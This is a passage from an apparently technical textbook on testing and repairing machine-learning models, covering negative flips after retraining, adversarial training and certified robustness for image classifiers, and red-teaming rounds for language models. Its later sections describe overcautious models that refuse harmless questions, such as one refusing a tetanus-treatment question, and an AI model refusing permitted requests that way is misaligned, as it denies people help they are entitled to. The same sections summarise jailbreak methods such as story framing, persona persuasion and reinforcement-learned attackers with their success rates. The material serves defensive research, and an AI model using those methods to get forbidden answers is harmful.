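If the development data already contain enough examples of a difficult condition, the developers can give each one more weight in training. Training usually minimises the average error, so a condition that appears in 2% of the images gets 2% of the weight. Giving those images five times the weight raises their share to about 9%.

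Zhang and colleagues tried this on bicycles partly hidden by a person, a slice that their program had found. They started with a trained detector and fine-tuned it on all the bicycle images in the COCO training set:

| Training | Average precision for bicycles |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning with more weight on the slice | 33.6 |

The two fine-tuned results are averages of three runs. Both methods used the same images, so the results are good evidence that the weighting itself helped. The figures cover only bicycles, so a team repeating the repair would have to check that the detector still finds cars and pedestrians.

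Reweighting also depends on finding the right slice. In a hair-colour task where blonde hair was correlated with gender, the same repair method gave 88.2% accuracy for the worst-served group with slices found by the search program GH-ESD, and 60.0% with slices found by an older program, FACTS. If a small slice is given too much weight, the model may memorise it or learn its wrong labels.

### What the retrained model gets wrong

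In the sunlight example, the developers add the 4,000 new images to the original 40,000, retrain, and run both models on the same test images:

| Slice | Images | Old model wrong | Old wrong, new right | Old right, new wrong | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright sunlight | 500 | 130 | 85 | 10 | 55 |
| Night | 600 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| Everything else | 3,900 | 222 | 52 | 35 | 205 |
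| Total | 5,000 | 400 | 145 | 85 | 340 |

Accuracy has risen from 92.0% to 93.2%, but the lower confidence bound of 92.6% is still below the threshold. The error rate in sunlight has fallen from 26% to 11%, but at night it has risen from 8% to 13%. The increase at night is very unlikely to be due to chance. If improvements and regressions were equally likely, the probability that at least 40 of the 48 changes at night would be regressions is less than one in 100,000.

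A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips, which in the example is 85 out of 5,000, or 1.7%. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right instead, which gives 1.8% here but a much higher figure when the old model was poor. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure of the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is 85 out of 340, or 25%.

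Because the same parameters process every image, a change that helps the model ignore sun glare may also make it miss a person lit by headlights. The risk is greatest when the model is fine-tuned on the new images alone, because training then doesn't penalise mistakes on the old ones. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on the old images forgetting. Including the old data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training on old and new data together still produces a high negative flip rate, which is the share of examples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

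Some flips are not caused by the new data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a model with a different architecture can learn from the same data, make fewer errors overall and still fail on cases the old model got right. The new model may also be vulnerable to altered inputs that the old one withstood. Developers can estimate how many flips retraining alone causes by retraining the old model on the old data with a new random seed and counting the flips.

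### Negative flips in language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips between successive versions of openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These updates replaced whole models, so they were much larger changes than the sunlight repair. Some of the results were:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old version right | New version wrong on these |
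|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MATH (mathematics problems) | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 gained about 430 correct answers and lost 365, so its score rose by only two percentage points even though results changed on more than a quarter of the 3,000 questions. The new Mistral version scored higher on MATH even though it failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved.

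The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the loss of ability, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and some of the old correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Consistent with this, Sheng and Lu found that flips on these questions were concentrated where the old model had low confidence. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and weakest in programming.

### Limiting negative flips

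*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several ways to reduce negative flips. Developers can use distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs as well as match the labels. They can combine several models in an ensemble, which averages out some accidental differences between training runs. They can also train the new model to stay within a set negative flip rate, or keep both models running and choose between their answers. Weight interpolation uses parameter values between those of the old and new models. A model that stays too close to its predecessor will also keep its mistakes, so each method has to balance preserving correct answers against fixing wrong ones.

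Sheng and Lu measured what happens when the old model stays available. They used signals such as the difference between the two models' probabilities to predict which answers were at risk, and sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. The results for three updates were:

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval (programming) | 29.4% | +1.8 points |
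| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP (programming) | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.7% | −0.3 points |

Random selection would have repaired about 10%, so the signals were informative. But the old model gave wrong answers to questions that the new one had got right, and only one update had a net gain. That gain is based on 5 of 17 flips, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that the method would help with the next update.

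A simpler precaution is to limit regressions in the acceptance criteria. For the pedestrian model, the developers could require that no slice's error rate rise by more than one percentage point. The sunlight repair would fail this requirement because of the night images, and the developers could retrain with more weight on those images. Active learning produces a new model trained on more data in every round, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures flips between a model and its successor. A limit of zero flips is rarely sensible because some come from wrong labels or borderline cases.

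### When more images stop helping

The developers can check whether collecting more data is worthwhile by retraining with different amounts of the new data. Suppose 1,000 extra images reduce the mistakes in sunlight from 130 to 80, 2,000 reduce them to 62, and all 4,000 reduce them to 55. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 images removed only seven more mistakes, so another 4,000 would probably remove even fewer.

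If 30 of the remaining 55 mistakes are on the overexposed images, the main fault is in the sensor, because training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. The car needs a camera that handles a wider range of brightness, a second sensor such as radar, or an operating domain that excludes driving into low sun. Testing at finely spaced light levels, as Pais and colleagues did for darkness, can show where performance begins to fall.

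The labels are a more likely cause if people can see the objects but disagree about what they are. Penquitt and colleagues replaced the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones: whether the object was a real human, and what the person was doing. If careful annotators still disagree after such a change, labelling more images under the same instructions will only reproduce the disagreement.

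Sometimes the labels follow the instructions, but the requirement is wrong. The KITTI dataset has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and sitting people. A model trained to find only KITTI's pedestrians learns to ignore someone sitting on the kerb, and training it on more images labelled the same way will make it do so more reliably. If the car must not hit anyone, the developers have to rewrite the requirement to include all people and relabel the data to match.

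## Training against deliberately altered inputs

Adversarial examples hardly ever occur by accident, so someone has to search for them, and a test on ordinary images can miss a model's weakness to them completely. Glare, by contrast, occurs in ordinary driving, so a large enough test set for a pedestrian detector will contain some, and collecting sunlit images helps the detector handle it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes one model with ordinary training for comparison. The model labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. If an attacker can change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, a change that is hard to see, the model's accuracy falls to 0.0%.

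### A small change to every number

The effect is easy to calculate for a very small model. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model reports a pedestrian.

An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.3 reduces the score most by lowering the first number, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.2, 0.5), the score falls to −0.1, and the model no longer detects the pedestrian. The score drops by 0.9, which is the limit of 0.3 multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3.

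Random changes rarely flip the model's decision. If each number shifts by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, this happens about once in 144 tries, so a test with random noise would make the model look very reliable on this input.

The difference between the effects of deliberate and random changes grows with the size of the input. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. If all the weights were equally large, an attacker could move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as random changes of the same size typically do, because the attacker's changes all push the score the same way and random ones mostly cancel out.

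Deep networks have the same weakness, even though they are not linear. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. A simple attack of this kind reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after an attacker has altered every example:

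min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker's change is δ, with size at most ε, and E is the average over the data. The inner max is the attack, and the outer min is the training.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. One training step works like this:

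1. Take a training image and add a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a fixed distance in the harmful direction.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues moved each value by 2 seven times, with a limit of 8.
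6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

In the two-number model, moving each number by 0.1 per step, without the random start, takes the score from 0.8 to 0.5, then 0.2, then −0.1. A fourth step would exceed the limit of 0.3, so the projection would undo it.

The parameter update then uses the altered input (0.2, 0.5). With a common loss function, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1, the weights change from (2, −1) to about (2.10, −0.74). The original input now scores 0.90, and the attacker can lower this only to 0.05, so the model still detects the pedestrian. An update on the original input would have given weights of about (2.16, −0.94) and a lowest score under attack of −0.04.

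A single large step would have found the same altered input, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the input is altered, and one-step attacks can be poor training material. Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large limit, networks trained on one-step attacks resisted only those attacks and had no resistance to several-step ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At the smallest limit, accuracy under attack was 22.7% with a one-step method and 23.8% with a several-step method. At the largest limit, it was 0% with the one-step method and 4.1% with the several-step method.

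The network also has to be large enough. Very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the strong attack gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training had made them accurate.

### What robustness costs

Each of the seven attack steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so this kind of adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that needing a larger model increases this ratio further. The leading entry on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images.

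These are some of the results on that leaderboard, where the attacker may change each colour value by 8:

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and an ordinary network | 95.19% | 69.71% |

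On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, the best model classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leader. The newest models on RobustBench date from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with published results for ordinary models. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 99.5% accuracy, and the leading robust model makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. The loss seems to be only about one percentage point against the reference model because that model is far less accurate than the best ordinary one.

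Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks rather than adversarial training. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the leaderboard. These comparisons are still imperfect because the ordinary models' results come from different sources with different training recipes.

Whether adversarial training is worth the extra mistakes it causes on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally bad, the leading robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than RobustBench's ordinary model when more than about 1.5% of images are attacks. The threshold is about 7% compared with a model that is 99.5% accurate on unaltered images but fails under every attack. A pedestrian detector attacked once in a million images would make fewer mistakes without adversarial training,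 but the training could still be worthwhile if one successful attack would be catastrophic.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues as showing that accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how well the training works. One can construct data for which this is true.

Suppose every image has one clear feature that matches its label 90% of the time and that an attacker can't alter. Each image also has 10,000 faint features, which average 0.03 for pedestrians and −0.03 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint feature is almost useless, but a model that averages them all is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each faint feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses the sign of the average, making the model wrong 99.9% of the time. To withstand this attack, a model has to rely on the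 clear feature, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this example. People recognise objects accurately and usually don't notice changes of 8 in the colour values. If the correct answer is whatever people see, a model that used the same features as people could in principle be both accurate and robust.

That argument assumes the altered image looks the same to people, which isn't always true. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes a lecture at which he showed two images altered within the limit of 8. One alteration had changed a model's answer from "house" to "road", and the audience, choosing from a short list, also said "road". Two images and a short list don't show how common this is. But where it happens, a benchmark that counts only "house" as correct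 penalises the model for giving the same answer as people, so part of the trade-off comes from how robustness is defined.

The practical evidence suggests that much of the early loss of accuracy on ordinary images came from the methods used to make models robust. In Bunzel's figures, the average accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models on these images rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 93.2% in 2023, though it was 91.4% in 2024. MixedNUTS is more accurate on unaltered images than RobustBench's ordinary model, but it runs two large networks and is still more than four points below the best ordinary model. These results don't prove that greater robustness always requires lower accuracy or more computation, but a team choosing a model today should expect one or both.

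### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the model classified 73.71% of the test images correctly and the attacks failed to change those answers. Other alterations that the attacks didn't find may still cause errors. A stronger attack on the same images can lower the figure but not raise it, so the figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was right 50.0% of the time under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

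A defence can make this limit very misleading by disabling the attack without removing the weakness. Suppose the developers of the two-number model round both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before calculating the score. A tiny change to an input usually does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The model looks robust because the attack fails, but (0.2, 0.5) still gives a score of −0.1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient.

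Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* distinguishes three causes: operations without a usable gradient, such as rounding; random changes to the input or the network; and long chains of computation in which the gradient becomes extremely small or large. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence.

### Defences that failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks circumvented all seven.

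Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 more published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that a checklist of five commonly used warning signs doesn't identify every case of gradient obfuscation.

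More recent re-evaluations have found smaller failures as well as large ones. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. Added to the leading CIFAR-10 model, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack designed to account for this operation reduces accuracy to 73.10%, slightly worse than the model without MeanSparse. Bunzel still ranks MeanSparse first because that ranking uses only AutoAttack.

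Attackers can also make mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concluded that a defence which combines a network's predictions at several resolutions was less robust than its designers had claimed, and that gradient masking had distorted their test. Fort, one of the designers, found that the attack code started each round from the previous round's altered image instead of the original, so the total change exceeded the limit of 8. It reached about 16 after two rounds and could reach 160 after 20. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that an attacker who is allowed to change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey.

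The researchers who had written the attack acknowledged the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with almost zero in the faulty test. He tested a stronger version of his own defence, so his result does not correct the original figure. It is also well below the leading CIFAR-100 model's 42.66%.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests its own defence for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The defence checks for a suspicious response to the image, and the adaptive attack is designed to cause a wrong answer while keeping that response low. When the attack gave no weight to suppressing the response, 39.6% of answers were correct. A weight of 0.1 reduced this to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 gave 34.7%, because the attack was then less focused on causing a wrong answer. Testing only weights of 0 and 1 would have overestimated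 robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points.

Researchers have repeated the early mistake with defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that these defences had usually been tested with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptations recovered substantially more private information.

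### Proving robustness with random noise

A proof of robustness removes the need to ask whether a better attack exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one whose answers come with such a proof. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

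Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the combined answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, R is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

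The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier the move would harm most. With the same figures, a change of size 0.5 can reduce the share of the most common answer from 90% to 61% at worst, and reducing it to 50% takes a change of at least 0.64.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the program estimates a lower confidence bound for pA from 100,000 noisy copies and uses 1 − pA as the upper bound for pB. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence level at 99.9%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on pA stays just below 1, and the radius can't exceed about 3.8 times σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. These are some of their results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

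| Radius | Right and certified to this radius | Right on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within the radius, the guarantee covers every attack, including ones not yet invented. But the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It applies to one image at a time, and to the combined answer rather than the original classifier's answer. The program abstains when no answer is clearly ahead, and an attacker may be able to cause this.

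The radius measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A radius of 0.64 allows someone to change a single colour value by 163 out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture, each can change by less than half a unit. RobustBench's ImageNet attackers may change every value by 4, for a total of about 6.1, so the certificate doesn't cover such changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes using other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes. Attackers look for changes outside the guarantee, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" aimed at certified defences.

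Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, which is too slow for a car. With only 100 copies of the image, the program answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images.

A proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best attack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so it is hardly useful.

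### Writing a robustness criterion

A criterion such as "60% accuracy under attack" is incomplete, because one model can have many robust accuracies. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a limit of 8:

| What the attacker used to design the changes | Attack steps | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A copy with ordinary training | 7 | 86.0% |
| A separate copy with adversarial training | 7 | 64.2% |
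| The network itself | 7 | 50.0% |
| The network itself | 20 | 45.8% |

The criterion therefore has to specify what the attacker knows. It is safer to assume that the attacker fully knows the parameters and the defence, because parameters can leak and secrecy may end while the product is still in use.

A robustness criterion has to specify how the input may be changed. The allowed change, together with the attacker's knowledge and aims, makes up the threat model. Allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 may suit a service where people upload files. Someone standing at a crossing can't edit the camera's pixels but could wear a coat with a printed pattern, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training against one threat model does not carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing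 with several measures of the size of a change, because a good result on one can hide a failure on another.

Finally, the criterion has to specify the attacker's effort. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 93.2% of handwritten digits correctly after one attack of 40 steps, but 89.3% after 20 attacks of 100 steps from different random starting points. The criterion has to cover more than computing time, because people found the 2018 and 2020 failures only by studying each defence and designing an attack for it.

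For a service that classifies uploaded photographs, a complete criterion might require at least 60% of answers to remain correct when:

- the attacker knows the parameters and every defence
- no colour value differs from the original image by more than 8
- the attacker uses AutoAttack, 20 random starts of 100 steps each, and whatever attack an outside team can design in four weeks

An image counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds, and the lower confidence bound on the share of images that pass has to reach 60%. The testers should save the altered images and measure the changes, which would have exposed the error that Fort found. The accuracy threshold for ordinary images should stay in force, so that the team can't make the model more robust by accepting mistakes that affect every user.

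## Rounds of attack and retraining for language models

A robustness criterion for images can limit the attacker to small changes, because the altered picture should still show the same thing. There is no comparable limit for text. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model can turn the request into a story, translate it, or spend five messages leading up to it. Developers can't search all of that systematically, so they ask people or programs to attack the model and see what they find. This is red teaming, and one round of it works like this:

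1. Red teamers, who may be people or an attacking language model, receive a list of forbidden behaviours and try to make the model produce them.
2. A grader, again a person or a model, decides which answers break the rules.
3. The developers train the model on the successful attacks, paired with the answers it should have given. Or they leave the model alone and train a separate classifier to block such requests or answers.
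4. The red teamers attack the new version.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. Step 4 has to be a new search, because replaying the old attacks only shows whether the model has learned to resist those.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

The research organisation Redwood Research made an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) sought methods for systems in which a single failure could be a catastrophe, using a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt by one sentence, and a classifier had to discard every continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophic failure.

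The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier rated as almost certainly safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

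| Average time to find a failure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The rounds doubled the attackers' work, and the remaining failures were milder, more often implied injuries than explicit ones. But giving the attackers a better tool cancelled most of the gain. Contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than they had needed to break the first one by hand.

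An ordinary test would not have detected the improvement. The first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations that the story generator had produced without any attack. Two misses put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.26%.

The final classifier also rejected 24.5% of harmless continuations. This did little damage because the generator could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same rejection rate would make a chatbot a poor product, because it would refuse about a quarter of harmless questions.

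### One round on three models

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) ran a full round with language models as the red teamers. Their attacking model plays several invented people, each with a biography and a few persuasion tactics. It writes a prompt, receives a grading model's score for the answer, and revises its most promising attempts up to ten times.

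Their results also show that "attack success rate" can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per prompt or per goal. Against GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one attacker wrote 6,740 prompts, of which 437 (6.5%) worked. But for 97% of the 50 harmful goals on its list, at least one prompt worked. The per-goal rate is the better guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve, and a criterion has to specify which rate it uses.

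For the retraining, the team took 300 successful prompts and paired each with a refusal that named the harmful goal and the tactic. They fine-tuned three smaller models on these, tested them on fixed sets of 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, and then let three attacking models search again:

| Model | Harmful test prompts refused | Harmless test prompts refused | Goals achieved by a search |
|---|---|---|---|
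| Granite 3.3 8B | 36.5%, then 99.0% | 2.0%, then 8.5% | 100%, then 34% to 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.0%, then 99.0% | 1.5%, then 5.8% | 49% to 91%, then 8% to 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8%, then 86.5% | 0.3%, then 0.5% | 100%, then 97% to 100% |

Depending on the attacker, attack success fell by 24 to 66 percentage points for Granite, 30 to 77 for Qwen and 0 to 3 for Llama.

After retraining, Llama looks much safer on the fixed test, but attackers using the new search still achieved nearly every goal. They needed about three to four times as many queries, but that is a small obstacle when a program sends them.

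Granite and Qwen became harder to attack and also refused more harmless prompts. Those prompts were everyday instructions, so the models probably refuse an even larger share of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Morasso and colleagues trained only on harmful examples and recommend adding harmless ones.

The second search used the same method as the first, and two of the three attackers had also written prompts for the training set. The gains for Granite and Qwen may therefore not hold against someone who attacks differently.

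### Hardened against one attacker, tried by another

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) compared several attackers built from the same small language model. One was only shown examples of toxic prompts. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a toxicity classifier rewarded them for each harmful answer they obtained. The team collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, trained copies of four target models to refuse them, and tried every attacker on every copy.

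Attackers trained for reward tend to find one attack that works and repeat it. One kept generating requests for ways to gain access to a secure network. A more elaborate method, GFlowNet, rewards variety, but it still often settled on a single subject, such as finding out where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, interrupts the attacker's training several times to train the target to refuse all the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker from scratch. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find new ones. This added about 6% to the training time, and the variety of attacks stopped growing after about five rounds.

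The table gives the average attack success rates for some of the attackers:

| Target model trained to refuse | Attacker shown examples | Simple reinforcement learning | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2% | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Prompts from the attacker shown examples | 1% | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| Simple reinforcement learning | 1% | under 1% | 37% | 55% |
| GFlowNet | under 1% | 7% | 2% | 28% |
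| Active Attacks | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

With no extra training, the success rate of attacks on the same models ranges from 2% to very high depending on the attacker. A team that had only the weakest attacker would therefore see no need for a second round. Training against a weak attacker also gives little protection from a strong one. When models were hardened against GFlowNet, only 2% of its attacks succeeded, but 28% of those from Active Attacks did.

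The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because all the attackers share a base model and a single classifier labels what is harmful throughout. Some of its labels are odd. One example of a successful attack is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. A model trained to refuse such prompts will score well against the attacker but won't help a nurse who asks the same question. Yun and colleagues checked that the hardened model still did well on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

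### What makes an attacker strong

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured safety of GPT-4.1 depended heavily on whether the attacking model had been trained against it. Several models attacked GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, using harmful goals from the public test set HarmBench. An ordinary model with 14 billion parameters succeeded for 60% of the goals. A version of it that had lost its refusals did slightly worse, at 55%, even though it would not object to the task. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, the ordinary model reached 91%.

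Rounds of attack and retraining usually rely on a classifier for offensive or criminal content, which may not recognise newer dangers such as a coding assistant that leaks data through a web link. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) start instead from a goal stated in plain language. A large model turns the goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme. A smaller model then learns to attack, receiving a low reward for unusable output, a slightly higher one for a proper attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that succeeds.

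An attacker trained this way may learn to fool the grader instead of the target. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore tested it on goals it had not been trained on, and graded the results with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, instead of the marking schemes. The trained attacker still did better than the same model without this training.

### Attack success and over-refusal

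Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender together, switching between them every ten training steps. They rewarded the attacker when the defender gave a harmful answer and rewarded the defender otherwise. To keep the defender from refusing everything, they also rewarded it for helpful answers to a separate set of harmless requests. They gave the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request were in a non-Latin script, because such answers might have confused the grader.

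The attacker got a head start because a defender learns little from weak attacks that it can easily block. Without the head start, HarmBench attacks on the defender succeeded an average of 7.1% of the time over three runs, compared with 4.9% with it.

The next table compares their defenders with one from AdvGame, an earlier method for training both attacker and defender. All started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

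| Defender | Attack success: HarmBench | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Over-refusal: XSTest | Over-refusal: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 6.4% | 11.2% |

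Two defender models have the same attack success rate on HarmBench, and both would meet a limit of 5%. However, one refuses 18.8% of XSTest's harmless questions and the other 6.4%, so only the second would also meet a 10% limit on these refusals. A limit on over-refusal alone would be just as inadequate as the HarmBench limit alone, because the untrained model would meet it despite an attack success rate of 85.9% on WildJailbreak.

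Over-refusal results also depend on the choice of test. On WildJailbreak, the AdvGame defender refuses half as many harmless requests as its rival. Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust on all four attack tests, but it also raised over-refusal on WildJailbreak from 4.4% to 11.2%.

During training, the attacker came to use only a few ways of framing a request, and techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this lack of variety is why 24% of a set of well-known jailbreaks (prompts people had written to get around a model's rules) still worked on their better defender, compared with 10.3% on AdvGame's.

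### What developers report about their own loops

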